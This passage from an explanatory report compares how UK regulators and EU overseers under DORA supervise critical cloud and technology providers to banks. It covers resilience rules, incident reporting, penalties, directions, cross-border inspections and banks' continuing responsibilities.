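5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively;
6. be open and cooperative with the regulators, and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

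The first five apply only to systemic third-party services, while the sixth applies to everything the company provides to financial firms. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties*, the regulators narrowed the scope of the first five when they finalised the rules, and will keep the narrower scope under review.

Eight operational risk and resilience requirements fill in some of the detail.

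| Requirement | What the provider must do for its systemic services |
|---|---|
| Governance | Appoint a suitably senior contact for the regulators, give staff clear roles, and apply the lessons of incidents and tests |
| Risk management | Identify, monitor and manage internal and external risks to the service |
| Supply chain | Manage risks from suppliers, and take reasonable steps to ensure that essential suppliers cooperate and give the regulators access to relevant information |
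| Technology and cyber resilience | Take reasonable steps to make the underlying technology resilient, and test it regularly |
| Change management | Assess, test and approve any change before introducing it |
| Mapping | Document the people, suppliers, assets and technology behind each service, and how they depend on one another |
| Incident management | Decide how much disruption is tolerable, prepare a playbook for incidents, and work with regulators and customers when one occurs |
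| Termination | Be ready to wind down or transfer a service in an orderly way and return customers' data |

The supply-chain requirement covers any supplier that is essential to a systemic service, however far down the chain. It gives the regulators some influence over data-centre companies and other subcontractors that they may be unable to designate. The change-management requirement deals with mistakes like the faulty update that caused the CrowdStrike failure. The regulators expect a provider to plan what it will do if a change goes wrong, which may mean reversing it.

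The rules mostly describe results and let providers choose the methods. They require arrangements to be "effective" or "appropriate", but do not set the number of backup data centres or a time limit for installing a security patch. This lets the same rules apply to companies as different in size as AWS and Form3, but leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what counts as compliance.

The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), a joint supervisory statement, explains how the regulators interpret the rules. It uses "must" for a binding duty and "should" for the way the regulators expect a provider to meet that duty, although there may be other ways.

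### Maps, tests and rehearsals

The map of a systemic service should be detailed enough to reveal single points of failure in the supply chain. The regulators suggest including data centres, backup sites, key staff, software, AI models, and supplies such as electricity and cooling. They expect the provider to update the map at least once a year and after any significant change to the resources essential to the service.

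The provider must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service, including at least one time limit, such as the number of hours before an outage becomes unacceptable. The provider chooses the number, but should base it on the risk to the financial system and take periods of peak demand into account. It should also encourage customers to say how quickly they need the service back, and must tell them the limit it has chosen.

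Letting providers choose their own limits is a weakness, because a longer limit is cheaper to meet. The regulators can object that a limit is not "appropriate". Customers can compare the limit with the recovery times they need, but those that cannot easily switch providers may gain little from learning that it is too long.

Scenario tests check whether the provider could continue a service within its limit. The tests start from the assumption that something has already gone wrong, so the provider cannot pass by arguing that a failure is unlikely. The scenarios must be "severe but plausible", which the regulators interpret as consistent with past events or a reasonable extension of them. They should regularly cover problems such as the failure of an essential supplier, a ransomware attack, a malicious employee, a power loss or a disruption during a major update. The provider normally chooses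 the scenarios, but should also run any that the regulators request.

Each provider also needs an incident management playbook, which sets out who makes decisions during an incident and how the provider will communicate with customers and regulators. It must rehearse this playbook with a representative sample of its financial customers. The regulators want customers involved because an internal exercise cannot show whether a bank would receive the information it needs. Banks do not have to take part, however, and the regulators acknowledge that an exercise with too few of them would be ineffective.

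The provider must tell its financial customers the results of its tests and exercises and any action it took in response. Technology lawyer Luke Scanlon expected this sharing of information with banks to receive a lot of attention in the months after the first designations, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*.

### Incident reports in three stages

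A UK provider must report an incident to the regulators and the affected financial firms as soon as practicable. The first report describes what happened, which services and areas it affected, and how long recovery is likely to take. The regulators also receive the names of the affected firms. The rules set no deadline in hours, but the regulators want the provider to put speed before detail if it has to choose.

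The provider sends an intermediate report after any significant change, such as finding the cause or restoring the service. A final report covers the causes, the planned repairs and the chance of a recurrence. The regulators normally expect it within 30 working days after the incident ends. The provider does not have to report near misses, but it should include aggregate data about them in its yearly self-assessment. It should also warn the regulators about an incident that is highly likely to cause serious harm soon.

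Providers must also notify the regulators immediately of anything that could seriously affect their systemic services or their ability to follow the rules. The PRA Rulebook's part on *Critical third parties* gives financial difficulty, lawsuits and investigations by other authorities as examples.

DORA's oversight provisions do not require providers to send the Lead Overseer a similar series of reports. The Lead Overseer assesses whether a provider promptly tells its financial customers about serious incidents, and it can demand the provider's incident reports. Routine reports of major incidents in the EU come from the financial firms. If a provider's fault affects 50 banks, the authorities may therefore receive 50 separate accounts of its effects, and the overseers may have to ask the provider about the cause.

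### Self-assessments and outside experts

A UK provider must regularly assess its own compliance and send the result to the Bank of England and the other two regulators. They ask for an open account of weaknesses, without an excessive "good news culture". The provider should say which tested scenarios would push a service beyond its tolerable limit.

A provider has an interest in making its own report favourable, so the regulators can check the report in other ways. They can demand information from the provider and from connected companies, including its parent. They can also ask for certificates, but they warn that these tend to confirm only that a control exists. For example, a certificate may show that a provider has a disaster recovery plan and tests it, but not that the tests were demanding or that the plan would work in a particular crisis.

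The regulators can require a review by a "skilled person", an outside expert who reports to them on a particular matter or collects information for them. Such a review could help when the regulators lack the specialist knowledge to judge a provider's technology themselves. The supervisory statement suggests that providers give affected customers a summary of the main findings and of any fixes they plan.

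### Deadlines for the first UK providers

By early December 2026, the only dated task to have fallen due for the first four UK providers was the interim self-assessment.

| Duty | Deadline | Date for the July 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with no set preparation period, including incident reporting | From designation | In force since 13 July 2026 |
| Interim self-assessment | Within 3 months | Fell due on 13 October 2026 |
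| Map of each systemic service | Within 12 months | 13 July 2027 |
| First version of the incident playbook | Within 12 months | 13 July 2027 |
| First playbook exercise with customers | Within 12 months, then at least every two years | 13 July 2027 |
| First scenario tests that meet the regulators' expectations | Within 12 months, then at least yearly | 13 July 2027 |
| First annual self-assessment | A year after the interim one | About October 2027 |

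The 12-month date for scenario tests is an expectation in the supervisory statement. The binding rule requires only that tests be "regular". The interim self-assessments of the five companies whose designation the Treasury announced in November should be due around February 2027.

The interim self-assessment goes only to the regulators, who use it to see how far a provider already complies and what to focus on first. Customers receive a redacted copy of the annual version, so banks that use the first four providers may wait about 15 months after designation for their first copy. Updates to older contracts with essential suppliers could take longer, because the regulators expect providers to make them at the first suitable renewal, which may be years away for some contracts.

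DORA has no similar timetable for meeting resilience standards. Most of its time limits start when the overseers act, such as by sending a draft plan or issuing a recommendation.

### Recommendations and binding rules

Providers have binding duties in both systems. Under DORA, they must cooperate in good faith, answer formal requests, submit to inspections, and reply to recommendations within 60 days. They do not have to follow the recommendations, which the ESAs call non-binding. DORA's oversight provisions also contain no resilience standard that a provider could breach. The Lead Overseer decides whether a provider's arrangements are good enough, but cannot order the provider to improve them.

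EU cloud providers are still subject to binding security rules under NIS 2 and other EU law on cloud services, and the Lead Overseer has to avoid duplicating the measures that NIS 2 requires. But other authorities are responsible for those rules, and their concerns extend well beyond finance.

In the UK, a provider must manage risks effectively whether or not a regulator has found a problem. The regulators can also direct a provider in writing to do something or not to do it. The general rules leave much to the provider's judgement, so this power may matter a great deal when the regulators want a particular change.

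In the EU, the Lead Overseer could inspect the shared login service and recommend a redesign, but the provider could refuse if it gave its reasons. In the UK, the provider itself should discover the dependence on the service when it draws its map, then test what would happen if the service failed. If it judged the risk acceptable and did nothing, the regulators could argue that it had failed to manage the risk effectively, or direct it to redesign the service.

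The UK regulators would still have to know about the fault. They rely heavily on the provider's own maps and tests, so they may also miss a dependence that the provider overlooks. Both they and the EU's overseers can investigate, but neither system guarantees that officials will ask the right question. UK and EU officials may therefore have similar knowledge of a provider's weaknesses, even though the UK has more direct means of getting them fixed. When a provider refuses a recommendation, the EU relies on public disclosure and on pressure through financial customers.

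Neither system treats a cloud provider like a bank. Angus McFadyen, another lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, summarised the UK position as "under oversight, not supervision".

### Protecting data as well as keeping services running

Much of the work so far concerns outages, but a security failure can do serious harm without interrupting a service. An intruder might copy a bank's files (a breach of confidentiality) or quietly alter them (a breach of integrity).

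DORA covers both. The Lead Overseer must assess the provider's ability to maintain high standards of "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data". It must also assess the physical security of data centres, and it can recommend changes to encryption and patching. Here too, the overseer assesses and recommends rather than setting binding rules.

The UK's main protection is its requirement on technology and cyber resilience. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators expect providers to monitor for unusual activity in or near real time, fix vulnerabilities promptly, and plan for preventive controls to fail sometimes. Scenario tests should include the deletion, manipulation or compromise of data. Providers must also return customers' data when a service ends, which protects customers' access to the data but does little to keep it secret.

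The UK definition of a reportable incident also covers attacks that cause no outage. A provider must report an event that affects its operations if the event seriously harms, or may seriously harm, the confidentiality or integrity of its financial customers' assets. The provider may not know whose data an intruder has reached, particularly if customers encrypted the files themselves, but it must still warn those customers. The regulators give the example of criminals who steal encrypted data now, hoping to decrypt it later.

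Even so, the UK regime is better suited to outages than to theft. A limit on tolerable disruption can require a provider to restore a payments service within four hours, but restoring a service does not make stolen data secret again. The incident rules would reveal the theft and might lead to better defences, but the regulators have to rely on the more general duty to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. This weaker protection against theft would matter to an AI developer, because someone who copied its model could run it elsewhere while the original service continued as normal.

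### The first oversight programmes

The ESAs have had about a year to examine their first providers. According to the guide they wrote before the designations, they hoped to learn what the providers sell to financial firms and what risks those services carry, then identify where the providers need to reduce those risks. They would base their recommendations on this information, and national supervisors could also use it when they oversee banks.

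The EU's rules on joint examination teams, reproduced by Springlex (2025), base the number of staff on each provider's risk profile and the planned intensity of oversight. One person may work on several providers, which makes better use of scarce specialists. Someone who has examined two hyperscalers may also notice more at a third. But the ESAs describe inspections as resource-intensive, and they have 19 providers to cover with the help of staff from national authorities, so they will probably have to leave many services unexamined in any given year.

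Outsiders will find it hard to judge the results because the recommendations are not usually public. National authorities receive them and tell financial firms about the risks, but the public learns of a recommendation only if the provider fails to reply or gives an inadequate reason for refusing to follow it. DORA does require the ESAs to report each year to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission on how oversight is working.

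In July 2026, the UK's FCA and PRA began by asking the new CTPs to engage with regulators and financial firms, including through testing and information sharing, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reported. They also asked financial firms to keep identifying, testing and managing their dependence on critical services. The interim self-assessments due in October should have given the regulators their first systematic view of where the four providers fall short.

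Cyber security is likely to be an early priority. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in July 2026 that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks to financial stability, and said this made it more important to put the CTP regime into operation. The Bank and the PRA planned to consult before the end of the year on policy for managing technology and cyber risks. Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee that had pressed for designations, said the committee would now focus on how the regulators implement the regime.

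The UK regulators and the ESAs have signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing information and coordinating their work. In their supervisory statement, the UK regulators also ask CTPs to hand over, on request, information they have given to other authorities, including a Lead Overseer under DORA. Where the law requires the other authority's consent, the provider must get it first. These arrangements could spare the five corporate groups on both lists some duplicate examinations and let the UK regulators act on weaknesses that EU inspectors have found.

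## What happens when a provider refuses, and how far the powers reach abroad

Only the provider can repair a weakness that overseers find in its systems. Under DORA, a provider that withholds information or blocks an inspection faces a daily penalty. There is no penalty for declining to make a recommended repair, so the pressure has to come from publicity and the provider's customers. UK regulators can order the repair but cannot fine a provider that ignores the order.

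### Blocking an examination in the EU

Article 35 of DORA, as published on EUR-Lex, makes a provider liable to periodic penalty payments if it:

- fails to supply information that the Lead Overseer has formally demanded;
- does not submit to an investigation or inspection;
- does not report, when asked, on what it has done about earlier recommendations.

Before imposing a penalty, the Lead Overseer must wait at least 30 days after notifying the provider of a demand and let it comment on the findings. If the provider still does not comply, the Lead Overseer must impose the penalty. The amount depends on how serious and long the refusal is, whether the provider acted deliberately or carelessly, and how far it has cooperated.

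The payments are meant to force cooperation, so they build up daily until the provider complies, for up to six months. The Lead Overseer must publish each penalty unless doing so would seriously endanger financial markets or disproportionately harm those involved.

A provider must report what it has done about earlier recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. If it has rejected a recommendation to redesign its login service and the Lead Overseer later asks what it has done, it must answer, but it can truthfully say that it has done nothing. The Lead Overseer can penalise the provider for concealing the fault, but not for failing to fix it.

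A provider that opposes an inspection risks losing financial customers as well as paying the penalty. The Lead Overseer must warn it that national authorities could require those customers to end their contracts.

### The size of the penalty

The daily maximum is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year. Six months is about 182 days, so the total cannot exceed about 1.82 days' turnover, or roughly 0.5% of that year's turnover.

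| | Provider with a yearly turnover of €100 billion |
|---|---|
| Average daily turnover | €274 million |
| Maximum penalty per day | €2.74 million |
| Maximum over six months | About €500 million |

Refusing costs a provider up to 1% of its revenue for as long as the refusal continues. That should be enough to obtain ordinary documents, which cost little to hand over, but it might not be enough if the documents would expose a flaw that could cost the provider several billion euros in repairs and lost sales. It is unclear whether the Lead Overseer could repeat the demand after six months and start a new penalty.

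The cap also depends on whose turnover counts. Suppose a group has a worldwide turnover of €500 billion, and its designated European subsidiary has €20 billion. The maximum would be about €2.5 billion if the group's turnover counted, but €100 million if the subsidiary's did.

The wording favours the smaller figure. Article 35 refers to the turnover of the "critical ICT third-party service provider", which DORA defines as the provider that the ESAs have designated. The legislators wrote "the group as a whole" in the criteria for designation and could have used the same phrase here. The word "worldwide" need not mean the whole group's turnover, since a European subsidiary can have customers on other continents.

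One argument for the larger figure is that DORA defines a provider as an "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can cover a whole group under common control. Another is that a court might hesitate to adopt a reading that leaves the penalty too small to compel a hyperscaler. But competition law has a different purpose, and DORA has its own definition of a group. Until a court rules on this, an overseer that used the group's turnover could expect a legal challenge.

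This matters most for AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, because the ESAs designated European subsidiaries of all four. For IBM, they designated the American parent company.

### Rejecting a recommendation in the EU

Article 42 sets out what happens after the Lead Overseer issues a recommendation:

1. Within 60 calendar days, the provider accepts the recommendation or explains its refusal. Technical standards in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) require a provider that accepts to set deadlines in its repair plan.
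2. The Lead Overseer passes the answer to the authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guidelines on DORA oversight cooperation* (2024), reproduced by Better Regulation, allow 10 working days for this. The same limit applies to reporting that a provider has failed to answer.
3. If the provider does not answer, or its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer publishes its name and the nature of the non-compliance. It can hold back if publication would do disproportionate damage or could seriously endanger markets or financial stability.
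4. The authorities tell financial firms about the risks behind the recommendation, and the firms must take these into account.
5. If an authority thinks a firm has not dealt with the risks properly, it warns the firm that a decision may follow within 60 days unless suitable contractual arrangements are in place.
6. As a last resort, the authority can order the firm to suspend all or part of its use of the service until the provider has addressed the risks. Where necessary, it can order the firm to end the contract.

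The final order in this sequence goes to the bank, which may have done everything it could to persuade the provider.

Keeping a well-explained refusal private seems sensible if the provider has found a cheaper way to reduce the same risk. But a provider that promises a repair and then delays may also avoid publicity, because it answered and did not refuse. The Lead Overseer could still demand progress reports, with penalties for not supplying them, and would send the reports to the customers' supervisors.

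Each customer's own supervisor decides whether to suspend a service. That supervisor is the ECB for the largest euro-area banks and a national authority for most other firms. It must consider how serious the remaining risk is, whether the provider acted deliberately, and whether leaving the provider would itself endanger the firm's business. It must also give the firm enough time to change its contracts and carry out its exit plans.

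Different authorities could reach different conclusions about the same provider. If separate warnings have not produced a consistent response and the risk affects a large part of the financial sector, the Lead Overseer can send the authorities an opinion. The opinion is not public and does not bind them, so one country could still suspend a service that its neighbour allows.

### Directions and bans in the UK

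Section 312N of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets any of the three UK regulators direct a critical third party. The regulator only has to consider the direction "necessary or expedient" for one of its objectives, such as financial stability. It does not need to show that the provider has broken a rule.

The regulator must consult the other two, give its reasons and allow the provider to respond. The provider can refer the matter to the Tribunal, an independent court. A direction takes effect only after the opportunity for review has passed, unless the regulator reasonably considers it necessary for the direction to take effect immediately or on a fixed date. A provider could therefore delay a less urgent direction by going to the Tribunal.

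The Act removes one reason a provider might have for refusing. If a regulator gives a direction to deal with a threat to the stability or integrity of the financial system, the provider is not liable for damages for following it unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. If a redesign ordered to protect banks interrupted a hospital's service, the hospital could not claim damages from the provider for following the direction, and might have to bear the loss.

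If a provider breaks a rule or disobeys a direction, section 312Q lets a regulator publish a statement saying so. Section 312R also lets the regulator forbid the provider to serve financial firms, forbid firms to use it, or attach conditions to its services. The regulator can treat different services and customers differently, for example by letting banks keep existing services but not sign new contracts. The provider and the affected firms receive a warning first and can go to the Tribunal.

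None of these sections allows the regulators to fine a provider. Section 312T requires them to publish a policy on how they will use censure and bans, but does not mention financial penalties. Other companies that are not banks can face fines. For example, the Bank of England's enforcement policy explains how it would calculate a fine for a company in the wholesale cash distribution market, starting with any money the company made from the breach. Customers of a CTP also cannot use the Act's general right to sue for damages over a breach of the regulators' rules, though they may still have a claim under their contracts.

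A financial firm that ignores a ban is more exposed to penalties than the provider. The Act treats the firm as having broken a requirement, so regulators can impose their usual penalties on it.

| What the provider does | Consequence in the EU | Consequence in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information it must supply | Daily penalty payments | Public censure, conditions or a ban |
| Blocks an examination of its premises | Daily penalty payments, and a warning that customers may have to leave | Possible entry under a court warrant; public censure, conditions or a ban |
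| Declines a repair that the overseers want | Possible public naming and pressure through customers | A regulator can issue a direction |
| Disobeys an order to make the repair | The Lead Overseer cannot give such an order | Public censure, conditions or a ban, but no fine |

### A costly redesign and banks that cannot leave

Suppose a hyperscaler's data centres all depend on one login service, and a redesign would cost €2 billion. The provider refuses to do it, arguing that better monitoring would reduce the risk enough. Banks that run their payments on its machines could not move within a year.

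In the EU, the Lead Overseer recommends the redesign, receives the provider's explanation for refusing within 60 days, finds it inadequate and publishes the refusal. The provider owes no penalty, because it has answered every question and admitted every inspector. Even if penalties did apply, they would be smaller than the cost of the redesign. A provider with a turnover of €100 billion would pay at most €500 million in penalties and avoid spending €2 billion on the redesign.

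The banks' supervisors then ask what each bank is doing about the risk. A bank can press for a change to its contract, put new programs elsewhere or pay for an emergency backup. If these measures fall short, its supervisor could order it to suspend its use of the service. But an immediate order would stop the payments that oversight is meant to protect, and the supervisor must give the bank time to leave, so a full suspension is of little use during the first year.

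The supervisor could act sooner on part of the service. It could stop banks from moving more programs onto the provider's machines, or require them to move the easiest ones off first. The provider would begin to lose business while essential payments continued.

In the UK, the regulators could direct the provider to complete the redesign by a certain date. The provider might go to the Tribunal and argue that monitoring would be enough. If it lost and still refused, it would be breaking the law, whereas a provider in the EU would not break the law simply by rejecting a recommendation. Many large companies would comply at this point, because they have other government contracts to protect and their directors would not want to explain to shareholders why they defied a regulator.

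If the provider defied the order, the UK regulators would face much the same difficulty as EU regulators. They could not ban the service during the first year, because section 312R requires them to be satisfied that a ban would not threaten financial stability or confidence. They could ban new contracts, impose conditions on existing ones or order a gradual withdrawal, if these measures also met the stability test.

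### Whether the threat is credible

There is reason to doubt the final sanction, a ban, because the authorities select providers that are hard to replace or whose failure could threaten financial stability. A ban would therefore fall on the providers that customers most depend on. A hyperscaler knows this, and that the public would blame the authorities if a ban stopped people's wages from arriving.

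An invented example shows how much this could weaken the threat. Suppose a full ban would cost the provider €10 billion in lost profit, while the redesign still costs €2 billion. A provider that considered only these sums would do the redesign if it put the chance of a ban above 20%, because its expected loss from refusing would then exceed €2 billion. If it put the chance at 2%, its expected loss would be only €200 million, and it would refuse.

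A smaller sanction might persuade the provider. Suppose a ban on new business would cost it €3 billion, and it thinks the authorities are 80% likely to impose one because existing services would continue. Its expected loss would be €2.4 billion, so it would make the repair. This works only if banks can put their new programs elsewhere, and some of those programs may have to run alongside the old ones. Even so, regulators would probably gain more from preparing limited bans they are willing to use than from threatening a complete one.

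The main reply to the objection is that most disputes should end long before a ban. Hospitals, retailers and governments, as well as banks, would learn of the refusal from a public notice, and rival providers would draw customers' attention to it. DORA also helps banks act together. In the earlier example of 50 banks and one fix, each bank did best by letting others pay. But when every bank receives the same warning and must satisfy its supervisor, none can safely leave the matter to the rest, so the provider faces the same demand from all its financial customers at once.

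Providers also face indirect pressure to comply. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, notes that UK providers must attend annual review meetings with the regulators, so a provider that refuses a repair will have to keep defending its decision. Governments can respond to repeated refusals with stricter laws, which would be worse for a provider than making many individual repairs. DORA's legislators relied on willingness to cooperate from the beginning, writing in its preamble that oversight "largely depends on the degree of collaboration" between the Lead Overseer and the provider.

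This reply is convincing when a repair costs little compared with the damage to the provider's reputation. It is weaker for a €2 billion redesign, because bad publicity hurts a provider less when its customers cannot leave. Publicity is also hardest to use against the most dangerous faults, because describing an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers. The Lead Overseer may also withhold information that could seriously endanger financial stability.

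The UK's power of direction is an advantage here, since a company that rejects advice may still obey an order. But without fines, the UK has no penalty between public censure and restrictions on business. A fine could serve as one without interrupting any bank's service, but it would have to be large. A hyperscaler would save money by refusing unless the expected fine at least matched the €2 billion cost of the redesign, which is four times the maximum under DORA's formula for a company with a turnover of €100 billion.

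### Why the EU requires a local subsidiary

The three largest cloud providers have American parents, so European authorities need a way to reach companies and data centres abroad. Under Article 31(12) of the European Union's DORA, financial firms may use a designated provider established outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. For the first designated providers, whose names the European Supervisory Authorities published on 18 November 2025, that period had ended by late November 2026.

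The rule is mainly meant to make penalties enforceable. A court in a member state can order the seizure of money or property there, but may be unable in practice to collect from a company whose assets are all in another country. The legislators also wanted a local company through which the provider could exercise its rights of defence. They saw no alternative to a subsidiary because other countries lacked comparable arrangements for overseeing these providers.

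The rule does not require the provider to keep data or machines in the EU. The provider's EU subsidiary could consist largely of sales staff and lawyers while engineers elsewhere ran the service. This keeps foreign services available to European banks, but it means a local subsidiary does not guarantee inspectors access to the people or systems they need to see.

By January 2028, the Commission must review whether the rule makes oversight of foreign providers effective, whether a subsidiary is necessary, and whether the rule has reduced European firms' access to foreign services.

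### Inspections outside the EU

The Lead Overseer must start with the provider's European subsidiary and premises. If these are not enough, Article 36 lets it inspect foreign premises used to serve EU financial firms, but only if:

- it considers the inspection necessary for its work;
- the inspection relates directly to services for EU financial firms;
- the provider consents;
- it has formally notified the relevant foreign authority, which has not objected.

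The most important limit on inspections outside the EU is that the provider must consent to them. A provider must admit inspectors to a data centre in Frankfurt or face daily penalties, but it can refuse an inspection in Virginia. Inspectors abroad also cannot seal rooms or files, summon the provider's representatives or request records of telephone and data traffic, all of which they can do in the EU.

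If a foreign inspection is impossible, the Lead Overseer must work from the facts and documents it has. It must record how the missing inspection affected its work and account for this in its recommendations. A provider that refuses access may therefore receive more cautious recommendations than one that shows its systems are sound. This gives it some reason to consent, but the incentive is limited because it can also reject the recommendations.

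The Lead Overseer can also require a designated European subsidiary to hand over documents about systems abroad. These could reveal a good deal about a shared login service without anyone leaving Europe. But the subsidiary might reply that only its parent holds the design records, and the two sides could then dispute whether it had failed to comply.

### Subsidiaries on the list and engineers in America

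Critics raised the problem of American parent companies soon after the ESAs published their list. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported concerns that the authorities' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

The concern is justified when the parent makes the decisions. A European subsidiary may sign the banks' contracts but have no authority to redesign software that the whole group uses. The Lead Overseer could send the subsidiary a well-founded recommendation that only employees of another company in another country could carry out. If the penalty cap also depends on the subsidiary's turnover, the parent risks less from a refusal to provide information.

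Naming a subsidiary also has advantages, because European courts can reach it and inspectors can enter its EU premises without its consent. Its parent benefits from European sales, so it has a reason to cooperate. Naming the American parent would make it clearer who is responsible, but inspectors would still need consent to enter an American data centre. The authorities therefore have to choose between the subsidiary, which is easier to reach, and the parent, which can order repairs.

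According to HSF Kramer, the UK Treasury told Parliament that it designates individual entities and looks for the most relevant one in each group. It chose companies in Luxembourg and Ireland for AWS, Google and Microsoft, and a UK company only for Oracle. The UK legislation has no equivalent of the EU's subsidiary requirement.

The UK regime does let regulators demand information from other companies in a CTP's group and from those that control it, including an American parent. Enforcing such a demand abroad could still be difficult. If a provider resists, the UK regulators' most dependable power is over banks at home. They can forbid banks to buy a service, wherever the provider is based, subject to the same test of financial stability. The EU's authorities have similar power over their own financial firms. Both regimes therefore rely on customers again when regulators cannot compel a foreign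 provider directly.

### The agreement between the EU and the UK

The ESAs and the three UK authorities announced their memorandum on information sharing and coordination on 14 January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the signing date as 12 January. Before signing, the ESAs checked that the UK's rules on professional secrecy were equivalent to their own, according to the European Banking Authority's *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

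The agreement is useful to both sides because some companies on the EU list, such as LSEG Data and Risk Limited, are British, and the UK has designated companies in Ireland and Luxembourg. DORA requires the ESAs to make an arrangement with a foreign authority to support inspections in its country. The arrangement must cover how the authority communicates its agreement to an inspection and how a representative can take part. The law firm Covington's *EU-UK Memorandum of Understanding on Cross-Border Oversight of Critical ICT Providers* (2026) describes the memorandum as putting into practice the cooperation that both regimes envisaged.

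Sharing information could also make a refusal harder to sustain. If UK regulators learned from the ESAs that a provider had declined to redesign a faulty login service, they could examine the fault themselves and, if they thought it necessary, issue a direction. A provider that uses one login service in both markets would probably have to repair it for both, so European banks might benefit from a power that their own overseers lack.

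But the memorandum gives neither side new power over a provider, and the EU still needs the provider's consent to inspect premises in the UK. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Katten calls it a non-binding statement of intent that can end on 30 days' notice. The memorandum also does not cover the United States, where the hyperscalers are headquartered. The ESAs would need a separate arrangement with an American authority to support inspections there.

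## Who stays responsible and who pays

Under both the EU and UK regimes, a bank keeps all its duties after its provider is designated. If a provider defies its overseers, the overseers may have to act through its customers, so both regimes depend on banks being able to cope with losing a supplier. Designated providers pay for their own oversight in the EU, while UK regulators are still deciding how to charge for theirs.

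### What a bank still has to do

Under Article 28 of DORA, financial firms "remain fully responsible" for meeting their obligations when they buy technology services. In the UK, the same duty comes from the older rules on outsourcing and resilience, which the FCA said the new regime "complements, but does not replace".

In the UK, senior bank managers are also personally responsible for their part of the business. Two respondents to the UK consultation wanted similar rules for executives at critical third parties. The Bank of England and the other two regulators replied that the law did not allow it. They can hold a bank executive to account for poor contingency planning, but have no equivalent power over an executive at a provider whose mistake caused an outage.

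A bank can prepare for a failure even though it cannot repair its provider's systems. For example, it can plan how its customers would get cash during an outage.

One respondent asked whether a bank could keep using a service after regulators had found serious failings in it. The regulators answered that the bank must decide for itself unless they have restricted or banned the service, so a bank cannot treat the absence of a ban as permission to keep using it.

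Designation is neither a licence nor an endorsement, and a company with weak security can qualify as easily as one with strong security. Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* gives the example of a financial technology firm that receives a questionnaire about its checks on suppliers. Replying that its cloud provider is a designated CTP would not tell the sender what checks the firm has made.

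### Whether banks will check less

Oversight may still make banks less careful. A risk manager who knows that the Bank of England examines AWS may spend less time on AWS, and a bank choosing between two suppliers may prefer the one that regulators oversee. UK regulators call this preference the "halo effect". Nine respondents doubted that limits on advertising would fully prevent designation from affecting competition, and twelve warned that the regime could entrench market concentration.

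Banks could check providers somewhat less without harm, because 50 banks auditing the same data centre do much the same work 50 times. But they might also neglect things that the provider's overseers do not manage for them, such as their own security settings, backups and exit plans.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50 banks share a provider, and an outage costs each bank 1 unit if it has no working backup plan and 0.4 units if it has one. Suppose also that oversight cuts the yearly chance of an outage from 4% to 3%.

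| | Chance of an outage | Total loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight, every bank has a plan | 4% | 20 | 0.80 |
| Oversight, every bank keeps its plan | 3% | 20 | 0.60 |
| Oversight, 12 banks let their plans lapse | 3% | 27.2 | 0.82 |

The provider has become more reliable, but the banks as a group are slightly worse off if about a quarter of them relax.

Crowding can raise the total cost of an outage even if it makes individual banks safer. If 20 more banks left less reliable suppliers for this provider, and all 70 of its banks had backup plans, each newcomer might be safer than before. But one outage would now cost 28 instead of 20. A bank has little reason to consider the larger total when it chooses a supplier.

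### Whether the safeguards work

The UK rules restrict how a CTP may advertise its status. It may state, fairly and clearly, that the Treasury has designated it, that the regulators oversee its systemic services, and which services those are. It must not imply that the regulators endorse it or that customers gain an advantage from its status, and it must take reasonable steps to stop anyone acting on its behalf from doing so. These limits should stop CTPs from advertising designation as a mark of quality, but banks can still read the public list and treat it as one.

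The regulators also expect a bank to justify its choice of supplier for any material service, and they do not accept designation alone as a reason. This is probably the more useful safeguard because it applies to the bank, which supervisors already examine, but it works only if they test the justifications. The ECB was finding outsourcing contracts that broke its rules long before any bank could use a supplier's overseer as an excuse.

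Better information could help banks check more effectively. Eight respondents wanted a fundamental rule that CTPs be open and cooperative with their customers. The regulators thought their existing rules were enough, but asked for "transparency by default" in added guidance. They also dropped a plan to give customers only a summary of the annual self-assessment.

A bank could read a CTP's thorough self-assessment without learning of a serious security flaw that the CTP has not yet fixed. Four respondents objected to draft wording that might have made CTPs disclose such flaws, which could help attackers. The regulators removed any requirement to disclose them to customers or to the regulators themselves, though the regulators can still demand information they reasonably need.

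The regulators' economic argument is less convincing. They suggested that CTPs might pass their compliance costs on to customers, and that higher prices could offset the halo effect. But when they considered whether providers might leave the market, they expected these costs to be small compared with the providers' operating costs, so passing them on is unlikely to put off many banks.

Four respondents proposed letting other suppliers volunteer for designation, so they could share any advantage it brings. UK law has no procedure for this, although the EU's does. Volunteering might help a smaller rival compete with a hyperscaler, but it would also make designation look more like a certificate.

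Together, the safeguards deal reasonably well with misleading advertising and give supervisors grounds to challenge a careless bank. They do much less to keep many banks from depending on one provider. Fifty banks could each have sound reasons for choosing the same hyperscaler, and the UK's rules for critical third parties do not cap how many may use it.

### What providers and customers wanted

The UK regulators received 62 responses to their consultation from providers, financial firms, trade associations, consultancies and law firms. Most respondents supported the regime's aim, but the Bank of England said that providers and financial firms often disagreed about how to achieve it. Providers wanted to keep compliance costs down by having regulators rely on their existing certificates, tests and internal processes. Financial firms wanted more accountability and more information from their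 suppliers.

A few respondents went further. One wanted to replace all eight operational risk and resilience requirements with a statement that the provider's practices were consistent with two international standards on information security. Another saw no evidence that providers needed to become more resilient, and doubted that the regulators were competent to oversee them.

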